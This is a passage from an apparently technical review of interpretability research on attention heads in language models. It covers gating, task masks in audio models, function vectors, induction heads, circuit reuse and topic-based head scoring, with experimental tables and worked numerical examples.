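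The 52.6% figure is compatible with Bair and colleagues' result that removing five heads halves Llama-3.1-8B's score on word problems, because many heads can help a little while very few are indispensable. A head counts as facilitating if the model predicts the solution even slightly better with it than without it, whereas Bair and colleagues looked for heads without which the model gets the answer wrong.

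### Several sets of heads can do the job

The heads identified as helpful often differed between the ten fits. Across the tasks, 84% of heads were facilitating or interfering in at least one fit, but far fewer had the same role in all ten. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of heads that were facilitating in every fit, followed by the percentage that were facilitating in at least one.

| Task | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.2-3B, instruction-tuned | Llama-3.1-8B |
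|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 1.2 / 72.1 | 1.5 / 67.9 | 0.7 / 72.8 | 1.4 / 68.5 |
| Common sense | 3.9 / 56.6 | 4.5 / 75.4 | 3.0 / 68.2 | 18.7 / 60.3 |
| Mathematics | 38.3 / 81.1 | 24.6 / 75.1 | 18.3 / 74.4 | 25.3 / 75.0 |

The ten syntax fits picked about 70% of the heads at least once and about 1% every time. This is closer to random selection than to full agreement. If each fit had picked 25.6% of the heads at random, the figures would have been about 95% and practically zero. Both would have been 25.6% if all ten fits had picked the same heads.

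Redundancy could produce this pattern. If heads A and B back each other up, the pressure to close gates can shut either head's gate but not both. A is then classed as facilitating if the fit shuts B's gate and irrelevant if it shuts A's, even though the model is the same. If the model has many such redundancies, many different sets of heads are sufficient for the task, and each fit finds one of them.

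On this reading, a head that is facilitating in every fit is probably necessary, while the other facilitating heads in any single fit represent only one way of doing the task. Mathematics has far more of these constant heads than syntax does. The distinction matters for controlling a model because preserving an ability requires keeping only one sufficient set of heads, but disabling it requires damaging every such set. Turning off the heads from a single fit may leave another set intact.

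Some of the disagreement may come from the fitting process. Gradient descent can settle on gates that are good but not the best, so ten fits could produce ten different sets of gates even if one set were clearly better than the others. Nam and colleagues recommend running several fits for this reason.

Interference varied even more between fits. For syntax, between 51% and 59% of heads were interfering in at least one fit, but at most 0.2% were in all ten. In Llama-3.2-1B, 72.1% of heads were facilitating at least once and 57.2% were interfering at least once, so at least 29% did both. A head can help in one configuration and do harm in another if, for example, a later head normally corrects its output but that later head's gate is closed. Any list of "harmful heads" to remove therefore holds only for a particular setting of the other gates.

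Heads that activation patching identifies tend to be facilitating. Nam and colleagues tested this in the instruction-tuned 3B model on six simple word tasks, such as giving antonyms or translating from English to French, where patching finds the heads that produce function vectors. They also tested patterns such as "flow, Started, flow", which the model has to continue by an abstract rule. On both kinds of task, the heads found by patching had significantly higher facilitation scores than the other heads. The comparison used each head's highest score from 10 fits (20 for the abstract patterns), because a head that looks necessary in one fit may be superfluous in another. Gating also marks many heads that patching does not. Nam and colleagues regard the methods as complementary, since patching is usually right about the heads it finds but misses many, while gating misses fewer but is less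 selective.

### Separating examples from instructions

To give the antonym of a word after seeing ten examples, a model must at least work out from the examples that the task is antonyms and find the antonym. Ordinary head gating finds the heads for both steps, but it doesn't separate the heads that identify the task from those that find the antonym.

Nam and colleagues therefore fit one set of gates to two versions of a task, one for the model to retain and one for it to forget:

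L_contrastive = L(retained version) − L(forgotten version)

Training lowers the loss on the retained version and raises it on the forgotten one, which should close heads that only the forgotten version needs. The specified negative λ adds pressure that should also close heads neither version needs. But as printed, both losses contain the same pressure term, so it cancels. Either the program differs from the formula or the pressure has no effect.

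They used the six word tasks in two formats. In the in-context learning format, the model saw ten word pairs and then a new word. In the instruction format, it saw a description of the task, such as a request for a word with the opposite meaning, and one example. They fitted the gates to five tasks and tested the model on the sixth, holding out each task in turn, so success required heads that serve a format across tasks. They ran the experiment in both directions.

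On the held-out tasks, accuracy in the forgotten format fell to zero or nearly zero. Accuracy in the retained format often held up, which rules out general damage in those cases. Of the six tasks, only English–French and present–past held up well both when the gates were meant to preserve instruction following and when they were meant to preserve in-context learning. Country–capital held up only when preserving instruction following, capitalisation and singular–plural only when preserving in-context learning, and antonyms in neither case.

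In-context learning and instruction following separated unevenly on the singular–plural task. Gates fitted to keep in-context learning lowered accuracy with instructions from 98% to 0%, as intended, and accuracy with examples only from 98% to 92%. Gates fitted to keep instruction following lowered accuracy with examples from 98% to 0%, but they also lowered accuracy with instructions from 98% to 21%. Using the second set of gates to switch off learning from examples would therefore also have removed most of the model's ability to form plurals on request.

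Nam and colleagues think that the heads used to understand a task may overlap with those used to carry it out. Alternatively, the model may have relied for plurals on the one example in the instruction format, in which case gates that disable learning from examples would hurt performance in that format too. An instruction without any example would test this. The formats also differ in length and layout, and the gates may partly reflect those differences. Still, the gates were tested on a task not used to fit them, so they must have captured something that the word tasks have in common.

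### Masks in place of instructions

Han, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report in *Heads up! Large Language Models Can Perform Tasks Without Your Instruction* that gates can select a task as well as suppress a format. They made language models perform particular tasks by masking some heads and keeping others, with no instruction in the prompt and no change to the weights. They conclude that models contain "functional pathways", structured groups of interdependent heads that are crucial for a task. They also found that suppressing heads outside the pathway can improve performance, much as Nam and colleagues found when they closed interfering heads.

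*AHAMask* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to audio language models, which combine a network that encodes sound with a language model that answers in text. Such a model can transcribe a recording, translate it or name the speaker's emotion, and a written instruction normally selects the task. The wording of the instruction can greatly affect the output. When Guo and colleagues put the transcription instruction for one model, SALMONN, in capital letters, its word error rate rose from about 2% to 12%. When they added "Male or Female" to a question about the speaker's gender, the model almost always answered "Male".

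Their mask has one entry per head, 1 to keep it and 0 to remove it. Gradient descent cannot adjust a number that jumps between 0 and 1, so for each head they train an ordinary number M instead:

S = σ((M + noise) / τ), with mask entry 1 if S ≥ 0.5 and 0 otherwise

The noise occasionally flips the entry when M is near zero, so training measures the effect of both settings. The backward pass uses the slope of the smooth function S in place of the jump. The temperature τ falls from 4 to 0.5 during the first 3,000 steps, which makes S more like a switch. Every M starts near 4, so all heads are on at first. After training, the noise is removed and each head whose M is at least 0 is kept.

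The training data consist of recordings and their correct texts, with no instructions. The loss is the usual next-token prediction loss on the correct text. For SALMONN, which has 1,600 heads in its language model, the finished mask takes up 200 bytes.

Guo and colleagues trained a separate mask for each of seven tasks. Five appear in the table below, including speaker verification, where the model decides whether a recording contains one speaker or two. The other two are describing a sound and transcribing two people talking at once. They tested SALMONN and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio, a base model and one that Alibaba fine-tuned to follow instructions. Each version of Qwen2-Audio has 1,024 heads.

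| Model | Condition | Transcription (word error rate) | Gender (%) | Emotion (%) | Speaker verification (%) | Translation (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALMONN | Instruction | 2.10 | 96.79 | 69.70 | 93.49 | 34.48 |
| SALMONN | No instruction | 12.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 15.14 |
| SALMONN | Random mask | 21.36 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 13.64 |
| SALMONN | Trained mask | 2.10 | 98.05 | 70.02 | 93.24 | 33.90 |
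| Qwen2-Audio, instruction-tuned | Instruction | 3.65 | 91.03 | 64.46 | 79.02 | 37.30 |
| Qwen2-Audio, instruction-tuned | Trained mask | 2.99 | 94.43 | 70.99 | 82.34 | 39.02 |
| Qwen2-Audio, instruction-tuned | Base model's mask | 156.87 | 0.00 | 10.23 | 0.02 | 5.89 |
| Qwen2-Audio, base | Instruction | 1.77 | 72.37 | 56.33 | 49.24 | 45.00 |
| Qwen2-Audio, base | Trained mask | 3.11 | 89.24 | 57.05 | 85.75 | 39.27 |
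| Qwen2-Audio, base | Instruction-tuned model's mask | 252.96 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 12.73 |

A lower word error rate is better, and the rate can exceed 100 when a model adds many words. The random masks keep as many heads as the trained ones. Without an instruction, the input to SALMONN contained no request for the speaker's gender, so its zeros there don't show that it can't tell voices apart.

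The trained masks match or beat the instructions in almost every case. The only sizeable exceptions are transcription and translation in the base version of Qwen2-Audio, the tasks it was pre-trained on. But the comparison gave the masks an advantage. For gender, Guo and colleagues trained the mask on 28,539 labelled recordings and compared it with one instruction they wrote by hand. SALMONN's answers depend heavily on wording, so a search for better instructions on the same recordings might have closed some of the gaps.

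The advantage was largest for combined tasks. When asked to transcribe a recording and then give the speaker's gender, separated by a vertical bar, SALMONN followed the format in only 16% of cases, compared with 98% when it used a mask trained on such answers. A mask also raised the share of cases in which the instruction-tuned Qwen2-Audio gave the two answers in JSON, as asked, from 0% to 58%.

### What the masks have in common

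The masks for SALMONN keep most of its 1,600 heads, with 1,525 kept for transcription and 1,146 for emotion. Guo and colleagues suggest that simpler tasks need fewer heads. However, their main experiments did not penalise open gates, so irrelevant heads tend to stay on. A kept head may therefore be useful or irrelevant, an ambiguity that Nam and colleagues' extra fits are meant to remove. When Guo and colleagues added a penalty for each open gate, the number of heads kept for gender fell from 1,259 to 299, while accuracy stayed at 98%. For transcription, the model made clearly more errors with a mask that kept 581 heads. Tasks do seem to differ in how many heads they need, but the counts without a penalty are a poor measure of that number.

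The similarity between masks is also hard to interpret. Guo and colleagues divide the number of heads that two masks share by the number that appear in at least one of them. The masks for ordinary and overlapping speech were the most similar pair in all three models, as expected for closely related tasks. In SALMONN, however, these masks keep 1,525 and 1,550 of the 1,600 heads, so they must share at least 1,475, which makes their similarity at least 92%. Two random masks as large as those for emotion and speaker verification would have a similarity of about 62%. Much of the difference between the two pairs in SALMONN could therefore reflect the size of the masks. Qwen2-Audio is a better test of whether related tasks use the same heads because its masks are smaller. Random masks of the sizes used for the two kinds of speech in its instruction-tuned version would have a similarity of only about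 50%.

One recording, in which a woman cries "I know, I know", hints at how a mask selects a task. The correct emotion is "Sad". Guo and colleagues switched on SALMONN's heads in order of their M values for the emotion task. With up to 847 heads on, the model produced nothing meaningful. As more were added, it answered "Happy", then "Neutral", and then, from 873 to 1,429 heads, "Sad". Beyond that it wrote "Someone is crying", and with nearly all the heads on it transcribed her words. On this recording, switching off the 171 lowest-ranked heads was enough to change the output from a transcription to an emotion label. The mask may work largely by suppressing heads that promote the model's default response, which lets the model give an answer it was already capable of giving.

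### An existing pathway or a small form of fine-tuning?

A mask can only remove heads, so the masked model uses only parts that were already there. Han and colleagues, and later Guo and colleagues, take this as evidence that the pathways were already there too. But training on labelled examples, with the same loss as ordinary fine-tuning, determines which parts are kept and how they fit together. *Focusing on Language* presents a similar technique as a form of adaptation. Its soft mask, which has 20 adjustable numbers and is placed on heads that matter for particular languages, improved accuracy on XQuAD, a multilingual question-answering test.

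The random masks in the table rule out the trivial explanation that removing the right number of heads, no matter which ones, triggers the task. They do little to show which of the two views is right, because a fine-tuned set of heads would also beat a random one.

Testing a mask on new recordings is more informative. If the mask switches on a general ability, it should work on recordings unlike those used to train it. Guo and colleagues trained the gender mask for SALMONN only on audiobooks and tested it on four other collections, including acted dialogue and recorded talks. The mask beat the instruction on all four. On Common Voice, a collection of volunteer recordings, the mask reached 90% and the instruction 51%.

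Transcription transferred less well. On the recorded talks, the word error rate was 4.01 with a mask trained on 280,000 audiobook samples and 3.65 with the instruction. A mask trained on 100,000 samples, half from audiobooks and half from Common Voice, lowered it to 3.67. Guo and colleagues suggest that the audiobook mask had captured a narrower task, such as transcribing clean audiobook recordings. One would expect this from a method that fits its training data, although the increase in errors was small.

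The base version of Qwen2-Audio provides the strongest reason to think of masks as fine-tuning. Its accuracy at identifying the number of speakers rose from 49% with an instruction, about the level of guessing, to 86% with a mask. This was higher than the instruction-tuned version's accuracy with an instruction. Guo and colleagues note that the base model's pre-training included little or no data for such tasks. The model may have represented the difference between voices without being able to report it on request. Alternatively, training on some 523,000 labelled examples may have assembled a way of comparing voices that the model had never used before.

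Guo and colleagues also swapped masks between the two versions of Qwen2-Audio, which have the same architecture. With the swapped masks, the models scored zero or nearly zero on gender and speaker verification, even though one version is a fine-tuned copy of the other and might well have kept a pathway formed in pre-training. Fine-tuning may have rearranged the pathways, or each mask may be tailored to the exact weights it was trained with. The input format may also have contributed, because the instruction-tuned version received its recordings inside a chat template and the base version did not.

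The swaps had some success. When it used the base model's mask to describe sounds, the instruction-tuned model scored 17.5 on METEOR, which measures agreement with human descriptions. It scored 23.0 with its own mask, 16.0 with an instruction and 13.8 with a random mask. Some of what the mask selects for this task therefore seems to exist in both versions of the model.

Guo and colleagues' results from repeated training differ from those of Nam and colleagues' ten fits. They trained three masks each for gender and emotion, with a penalty on open gates, and concluded that many different sets of heads work equally well. For gender, the masks kept 299, 319 and 300 heads. Judging by the differences they report, the first mask shared about 261 heads with the second and 250 with the third, whereas random masks of these sizes would share about 60. Keeping only the 230 heads shared by all three masks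 gave an accuracy of 98.05%, as good as the separate masks. The three masks therefore look like one core set plus different superfluous heads, which supports the idea of a pathway better than three unrelated sets would. But all three runs started with almost identical values of M, which may have biased them towards the same heads.

Two further controls would help decide between the views. The first is to vary the number of labelled examples, since picking out an existing pathway should take fewer than building a new one. The emotion mask for SALMONN did as well as the instruction after training on only 4,090 recordings, but training could go through these up to 176 times. The second control is to train masks on a model that has never learnt the task, or on one with random weights. If those masks also reached high scores, a high score could not be evidence that the pathway existed before the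 mask.

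## Finding task heads from what they write

Researchers examine the vector that a head adds to the residual stream to learn what information the head supplies. Closing the head's gate shows only how much the model depends on it. If the vector encodes a task, adding it to the residual stream while the model processes a prompt that gives no hint of the task should make the model perform the task.

### Building a function vector

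Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* with simple word tasks, such as giving antonyms. An antonym prompt contains ten word pairs, such as "big" and "small", followed by a new word on its own.

They began with a crude test in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 448 heads. They averaged the residual stream after layer 12, at the last token, over many antonym prompts. Then they added this average at the same place in prompts that contained a new word and no examples. GPT-J gave the correct antonym 24.3% of the time, so the residual stream does carry information about the task. To find the heads that put it there, they used activation patching:

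1. Run the model on intact antonym prompts and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers in other antonym prompts, so that "big" might be paired with "cold". The examples no longer demonstrate a task, and the correct answer becomes less likely.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and record how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
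4. Do this for every head on 18 tasks, average each head's gains over the tasks, and select the ten heads with the largest gains.
5. Add up the average outputs of these ten heads on intact antonym prompts.

The sum is the function vector for antonyms. In symbols, with āₜ for a head's average output on task t, y for the correct answer and A for the selected heads,

gain = P(y | shuffled prompt, head's output replaced by āₜ) − P(y | shuffled prompt)

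vₜ = Σ āₜ over the heads in A

If the correct answer has a probability of 10% on a shuffled prompt and 15% after patching, the head's gain is 0.05. The best head in GPT-J had an average gain of about 0.053, so no single head restores the task.

The sum of ten heads' outputs does much better. When Todd and colleagues added the antonym vector at layer 9, about a third of the way through the model, GPT-J gave the correct antonym for 48.2% of words without seeing any examples. The table shows average accuracy on six tasks (antonyms, capitalisation, capital cities, French translation, past tenses and plurals), counting only questions that the model answers correctly when it sees ten proper examples.

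| Model | Vector added | Shuffled examples | No examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | None | 39.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-J | Average of the whole residual stream | 79.5% | 9.5% |
| GPT-J | Function vector | 90.8% | 57.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | None | 52.3% | 8.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | Function vector | 96.5% | 83.8% |

On prompts without examples, the vector gave GPT-J an accuracy of 83.2% on capital cities but 19.7% on past tenses, and it had little effect on synonyms or sentiment. Yin and Steinhardt later built function vectors in 12 models. In most of them, adding the vector to shuffled prompts restored accuracy to roughly its level with proper examples.

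A function vector also works in ordinary sentences. When a sentence starts by asking what "limitless" means, GPT-J continues with "without limits", but with the antonym vector it writes "finite". Across many words, the vector raised the share of antonyms after this opening from 1.5% to 55.2%. It still raised the share from 2.4% to 52.7% when the opening introduced a synonym. The vector therefore does more than reproduce the layout of the prompts it came from.

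### A trigger for later layers

A function vector might work merely by making certain words more likely. A transformer's last step compares the residual stream with a vector for each token in the vocabulary (the token's unembedding vector), and the tokens that match best become the most probable. Todd and colleagues applied this step directly to the function vectors. The vector for capital cities mainly promoted words such as "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", and the one for plurals promoted plural nouns.

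But promoting the right words is not enough. Todd and colleagues built a substitute vector that promoted the antonym vector's top 100 words to the same degree, and accuracy without examples was only 4.8%. A substitute that matched the antonym vector's effect on the entire vocabulary reached 39.6%, compared with 48.2% for the original.

The antonym vector v apparently triggers a computation that later layers carry out, rather than acting as a fixed step from one word to another. If adding v turned the vector for "big" into the vector for "small", adding v again would have to turn "small" back into "big". Then 2v = 0, so v = 0 and the two words would have the same vector. One fixed vector can produce antonyms in both directions only if later layers treat the two words differently. The vector's effect also falls to nearly zero when Todd and colleagues add it in the last third or so of the layers,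 where a direct boost to certain words would still work.

Some function vectors can be combined. To get a vector for naming the capital of the last country in a list, Todd and colleagues started with the vector for naming the first country's capital, added the one for copying the last item, and subtracted the one for copying the first. With this combined vector and no examples, GPT-J was right 60% of the time, compared with 32% when given ten examples. But when the same method was used for translating the last word into French, the model was right only 6% of the time, compared with 45% from examples. Information about which item to use can thus be separated from information about what to do with it for some tasks, but not all.

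Researchers still use the method. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) describes an attempt to build a function vector for understanding negated sentences and test it on sentences the model has not seen.

### The same heads with different outputs

Todd and colleagues use the same ten heads in GPT-J for every task, so the heads are not specific to antonyms. Only their average outputs change between tasks. The selection method favours heads that help with many tasks, because it averages the gains over 18 tasks and so gives a low rank to a head that helps with only one. But the gains for individual tasks also show a fairly consistent set of heads. The antonym vector and the French vector therefore differ mainly in what the same heads write.

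A head can therefore carry information about many tasks without being specific to any of them. Removing such heads should harm many tasks at once, but adding a vector built from their outputs can steer the model to a single task.

Yin and Steinhardt's knock-outs suggest that function-vector heads can serve tasks other than those used to find them. They used 26 tasks to select the heads and 19 others to test the effect of removing them, although some of the 19 were variations on existing tasks. Removing the heads substantially lowered accuracy on the new tasks.

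### Function-vector heads and induction heads

On prompts with examples, the ten heads in GPT-J attend mainly to the examples' answers. Induction heads would do the same, because they attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Only three of the ten also behave like induction heads on repeated sequences of random tokens. It was therefore unclear which of the two mechanisms matters more for learning from examples.

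Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They ranked each model's heads by induction score and by function-vector score, and took the top 2% from each ranking, or about 20 heads in a model with 1,024. The two groups shared no heads in seven of the models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the other five. The scores were still correlated. In most models, the top function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads ranked similarly high for function vectors.

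This correlation can distort a knock-out experiment. Removing the heads with the highest induction scores also removes some that carry function vectors, so the experimenter may attribute the damage to the loss of induction. Yin and Steinhardt therefore ran two versions of the experiment. In both, they replaced the outputs of 1% to 20% of the heads with averages and compared the damage with that from removing random heads. In the first version, they removed the top-ranked heads of each type. In the second, they kept the top function-vector heads in place when testing induction heads, and vice versa.

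In the first version, removing induction heads did more harm than removing random ones, and the damage came closer to that from removing function-vector heads as more heads were removed. In the second version, removing induction heads from the larger models did barely more harm than removing random ones, while removing function-vector heads still caused a large drop in performance. The gap between the effects of the two kinds of head grew with model size, and in the smallest model their effects were similar.

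*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* introduced a measure of how much a model benefits from a longer context. This measure gave the opposite result. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads changed it more than removing function-vector heads did, though the difference shrank in larger models.

The selection criteria favour the function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt selected these heads for their effect on the answers to prompts with examples, which is close to what the knock-out measures, but selected induction heads for their attention on random tokens. Testing on separate tasks reduces this advantage but does not remove it. This does not affect the result that large models can do without most of their induction heads on prompts with examples, because that result depends only on the comparison with random heads.

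### Recognising a task and learning it

Learning from examples has at least two parts. If a prompt contains film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", the model must recognise that the answer should be one of these two words and learn which reviews get which label. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) looked for heads that specialise in each part by measuring the direction of each head's output.

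Take a head's output a at the last token. The recognition score is the length of the part of a that lies in the space spanned by the labels' unembedding vectors. The learning score measures how far this part favours the correct label over the wrong ones:

recognition = ‖Pa‖

learning = average over wrong labels w of a · (u_c − u_w), divided by ‖Pa‖

Here P projects onto the space of the labels, and u_c and u_w are the unembedding vectors of the correct label and a wrong label.

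Suppose "positive" has the vector (1, 0, 0), "negative" has (0, 1, 0), and the third entry stands for everything else. The correct answer is "positive". A head that writes (3, 3, 0) has a recognition score of √18, or about 4.2, and a learning score of 0, because it strongly promotes both labels without helping to choose between them. A head that writes (2, −1, 0) has a lower recognition score, about 2.2, but a learning score of 3 / 2.2, or about 1.3. A head that writes (0, 0, 5) has a large output but contributes to neither part.

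Yang and colleagues ranked the heads in six Llama, Qwen and Yi models with up to 34 billion parameters, using prompts with eight examples from text-classification datasets. The top recognition heads and the top learning heads overlapped little, and induction heads were much more like the recognition heads. In Llama-3-8B, the top 10% of induction heads ranked on average at about the top 20% for recognition, but only at about the top 50% for learning, no better than an average head. Knocking out heads affected recognition and learning separately. When they steered the model with the heads' outputs, the recognition heads moved the residual stream towards the labels as a group, while the learning heads turned it towards the correct label.

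Induction heads may have seemed dispensable to Yin and Steinhardt partly because many of their tasks, such as giving antonyms, have thousands of possible answers, so copying answers from the examples is of little use. In classification, the examples nearly always include the right answer. Yang and colleagues see their result as agreeing with a strong overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads in Yin and Steinhardt's study, but that study reported little overlap between the top-scoring heads of each type and only a correlation between the two sets of scores.

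Recognising labels and choosing between them are operations that almost any classification task requires. The division is therefore real but runs across tasks.

### One circuit for names and colours

The word tasks used for function vectors all have the same layout, which might exaggerate how much they share. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, used GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 heads, to compare two tasks that look quite different. In the first, the prompt introduces Matthew and Robert and ends with "Robert gave a ring to", which the model should complete with "Matthew". In the second, the prompt lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the pencil's colour.

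Merullo and colleagues used path patching, a refinement of activation patching. Ordinary patching lets a head's changed output affect everything that comes later. In path patching, the experimenter keeps all but a chosen few of the later heads at their original outputs to isolate the effect of one head on another. They started with the heads that directly affect the answer and worked backwards.

The model uses much the same procedure for both tasks. Early heads detect a repeated word, "Robert" in the first task and "pencil" in the second. Late heads, known as mover heads, copy whichever word they attend to into the prediction. The step between differs. For names, three inhibition heads use the repetition to keep the mover heads from attending to "Robert", and a "negative mover" head makes "Robert" less likely. For colours, three other heads collect information about which object the question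 concerns, which directs the mover heads to the right colour. Of the 32 heads that mattered for at least one task, 25 mattered for both.

The model always named one of the three colours in the list, but it was right only 49.6% of the time. When Merullo and colleagues stopped the three collecting heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, which is about chance. When they did the same to three random heads from those layers, accuracy was 49.9%.

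The inhibition heads were active in the colour task too, but they spread their attention over all the colours, including the correct one. Merullo and colleagues therefore forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover to divide their attention equally between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes. Redirecting only the inhibition heads gave an accuracy of 81.5%, and redirecting only the negative mover gave 78.1%.

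The experimenter has to know the wrong answers in advance, so no one could use this repair in practice. The result for the negative mover is also unsurprising, because the head lowers the score of whatever it attends to, and pointing it at the wrong colours almost determines the answer. The inhibition heads provide better evidence, since most of their effect depends on the mover heads. After the intervention, the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the correct answer. The heads therefore interacted as they do in the name task, even though the text was about coloured objects.

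The 78% overlap between these tasks may not be typical, because Merullo and colleagues chose them suspecting that they used a similar procedure. They note that a known circuit in GPT-2 Small for deciding which number is greater shares essentially no heads with the circuit for names. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports partial reuse of heads between a symbolic version of a task and one in ordinary language, and warns against assuming either reuse or its absence in a new setting. Both versions required a yes-or-no answer, so the shared heads might combine the evidence or only prepare the answer. The same doubt applies to Merullo's tasks, because both end in copying one of a few words from the prompt.

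### Scoring heads by topic

Some heads might write about the same topic whatever the task, rather than different things for different tasks. In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) searched for such heads by describing each head's outputs in terms of a few words.

Applying the unembedding step to an intermediate vector, as Todd and colleagues did with function vectors, is known as the logit lens. It lists the words that one vector promotes. On a single prompt this can be noisy, and the top words are often variants of one another. Basile and colleagues instead analyse a head's outputs on many prompts together, with an algorithm from signal processing called simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit. It repeats three steps:

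1. For every word, take the dot product of its unembedding vector with the head's output on each prompt, and add up the absolute values. Choose the word with the largest total.
2. Find the combination of the words chosen so far that comes closest to the original outputs.
3. Subtract this combination from the outputs, and continue with what is left.

Suppose a model has only three words, "red" with the vector (1, 0, 0), "blue" with (0, 1, 0) and "seven" with (0, 0, 1). The table shows a head over two rounds.

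| Prompt | Head's output | Left after "red" | Left after "red" and "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| 2 | (0, 3, 0) | (0, 3, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| 3 | (3, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |

In the first round, "red" has a total of 4 + 0 + 3 = 7, compared with 4 for "blue" and 2 for "seven", so the algorithm picks "red". In the second round it picks "blue". The second step fits all the chosen words again because the unembedding vectors of a real model are not at right angles, so adding "blue" can change the best weight for "red".

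To score heads for a topic, Basile and colleagues allow only words from that topic and measure how much of the variation in a head's outputs these words explain. For simplicity, we can measure the variation in the example as the sum of all squared entries, which is 37. Removing the two colours leaves 2, so colours explain 35/37, or about 95%. "Seven" alone would explain about 5%, so this head would rank high for colours and low for numbers.

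In Mistral-7B, which has about a thousand heads, the method found some with consistent topics on trivia questions. The first five words for one head were "December", "July", "April", "October" and "February". Another head produced mainly numbers, and a third nationalities. The logit lens gave less consistent lists, and its top five words for the month head included "Sunday" and "breakfast".

The score has some limitations. A head with tiny outputs can rank high, because the score is a share of that head's own variation. A head that makes colour words less likely scores as well as one that promotes them, because both the absolute values and the explained variation ignore the sign. The method may also miss heads that supply information to later layers in a form that does not resemble words. For example, Todd and colleagues found a function vector that made GPT-J translate into French but decoded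 to meaningless tokens.

### Flipping the chosen heads

A high score shows what a head writes, but not that the model uses it. Basile and colleagues tested this by multiplying the outputs of the highest-ranked heads by −1, which is a stronger intervention than a knock-out. If a head contributes 4 towards "red", knocking it out reduces that contribution to 0, while flipping its sign changes it to −4 and pushes the model away from the word. A drop in performance after flipping therefore doesn't prove that the model depends on the head.

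As a control, they flipped an equal number of random heads from the same layers, excluding any the method had selected, and repeated this with ten random sets. Matching the layers matters because changing an early layer can affect more of the later computation than changing a late one.

They first tried to disrupt country names in Mistral-7B's answers to trivia questions. Country names make up just over 6% of the answers in the test set. Flipping eight heads, 0.8% of the total, noticeably lowered scores on questions whose answer is a country. Scores on other questions fell more gradually as the number of flipped heads grew, and flipping random heads had no significant effect. Flipping heads chosen with the logit lens lowered both kinds of score equally, so those heads mattered for answering questions but were not specific to countries.

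There is no complete list of toxic words to start from, so Basile and colleagues used another model to pick out toxic words from Mistral's replies, then ranked the heads using some of those words. Flipping 32 heads reduced the number of replies that a classifier labelled toxic to 66% of the original on one set of prompts and 49% on another. With random heads, the figures were 113% and 95%. Toxic words that weren't used to choose the heads also became rarer, falling to 72% and 56%, so the heads affect more than the words used to choose them. Both measures count only toxicity, so they don't show whether the replies also became less coherent or less helpful.

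### Digits, colours and captions

Basile and colleagues then tested LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a version of Mistral-7B further trained to answer questions about images. The model had to classify each image by answering with a class name from a list. They chose heads separately for each dataset, using the words in its class names. The table gives accuracy after flipping 32 heads, as a percentage of the intact model's accuracy.

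| Dataset | Images | Selected heads | Random heads (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 12% | 99% |
| SVHN | House numbers | 17% | 102% |
| GTSRB | Traffic signs | 3% | 88% |
| EuroSAT | Satellite images | 42% | 74% |
| RESISC45 | Satellite and aerial images | 46% | 93% |
| DTD | Textures | 58% | 96% |

They also tested each dataset's heads on the other datasets, as Li, Wang and colleagues had done with BERT. The lists of heads for the two digit datasets overlapped substantially, as did those for the two datasets of overhead images. Flipping the heads for either digit dataset also made the model worse at classifying traffic signs, which often contain numbers. So these heads correspond to a topic that several datasets share.

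Basile and colleagues suggest that some of these heads contribute to recognising numbers, but the heads may only help the model write them. The method selects heads that promote number words, and the test counts an answer as correct only if the model produces the exact class name. A model that recognised a 7 but could not write "7" would therefore fail as badly as one that did not recognise it. Asking whether two images show the same digit would separate the two explanations, because the answer would contain no number.

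This ambiguity matters less for image captions, where the ability being studied is writing about a topic. Basile and colleagues flipped heads for colours, sentiments and quantities to suppress the topic, or multiplied their outputs by 5 to strengthen it. The table gives the number of topic words in the captions and the captions' quality, both as percentages of the original values. CIDEr measures quality by scoring agreement with human-written captions.

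| Topic | Intervention | Topic words | Caption quality | Topic words with random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | Flip 16 heads | 18% | 91% | 115% |
| Sentiments | Flip 16 heads | 10% | 98% | 132% |
| Quantities | Flip 16 heads | 10% | 83% | 103% |
| Colours | Multiply 32 heads by 5 | 244% | 89% | 96% |
| Sentiments | Multiply 32 heads by 5 | 457% | 88% | 102% |
| Quantities | Multiply 32 heads by 5 | 161% | 90% | 93% |

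For example, the original model described "a small dachshund wearing a pink sweater". Flipping the colour heads removed the sweater's colour but left the rest of the caption unchanged. Amplifying them made the model describe a black and brown dog in a pink sweater. These opposite effects are good evidence that the heads control how much the model writes about the topic. But more topic words don't necessarily make a caption more accurate. Amplifying the quantity heads changed "two women walking dogs" into three people walking two dogs.

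The selection depends on a good list of words and the right number of heads. In Google's Gemma 3 12B, Basile and colleagues had to limit the sentiment list to single-token words, because longer words led the method to heads that write individual letters. Flipping 32 heads was also too crude in some cases, since flipping even random heads cut the model's accuracy on traffic signs to 41% of the original. In captioning, eight heads usually worked better than 16 or 32 in Gemma and in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which both have fewer heads than LLaVA.

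## Steering by switching off, amplifying or redirecting heads

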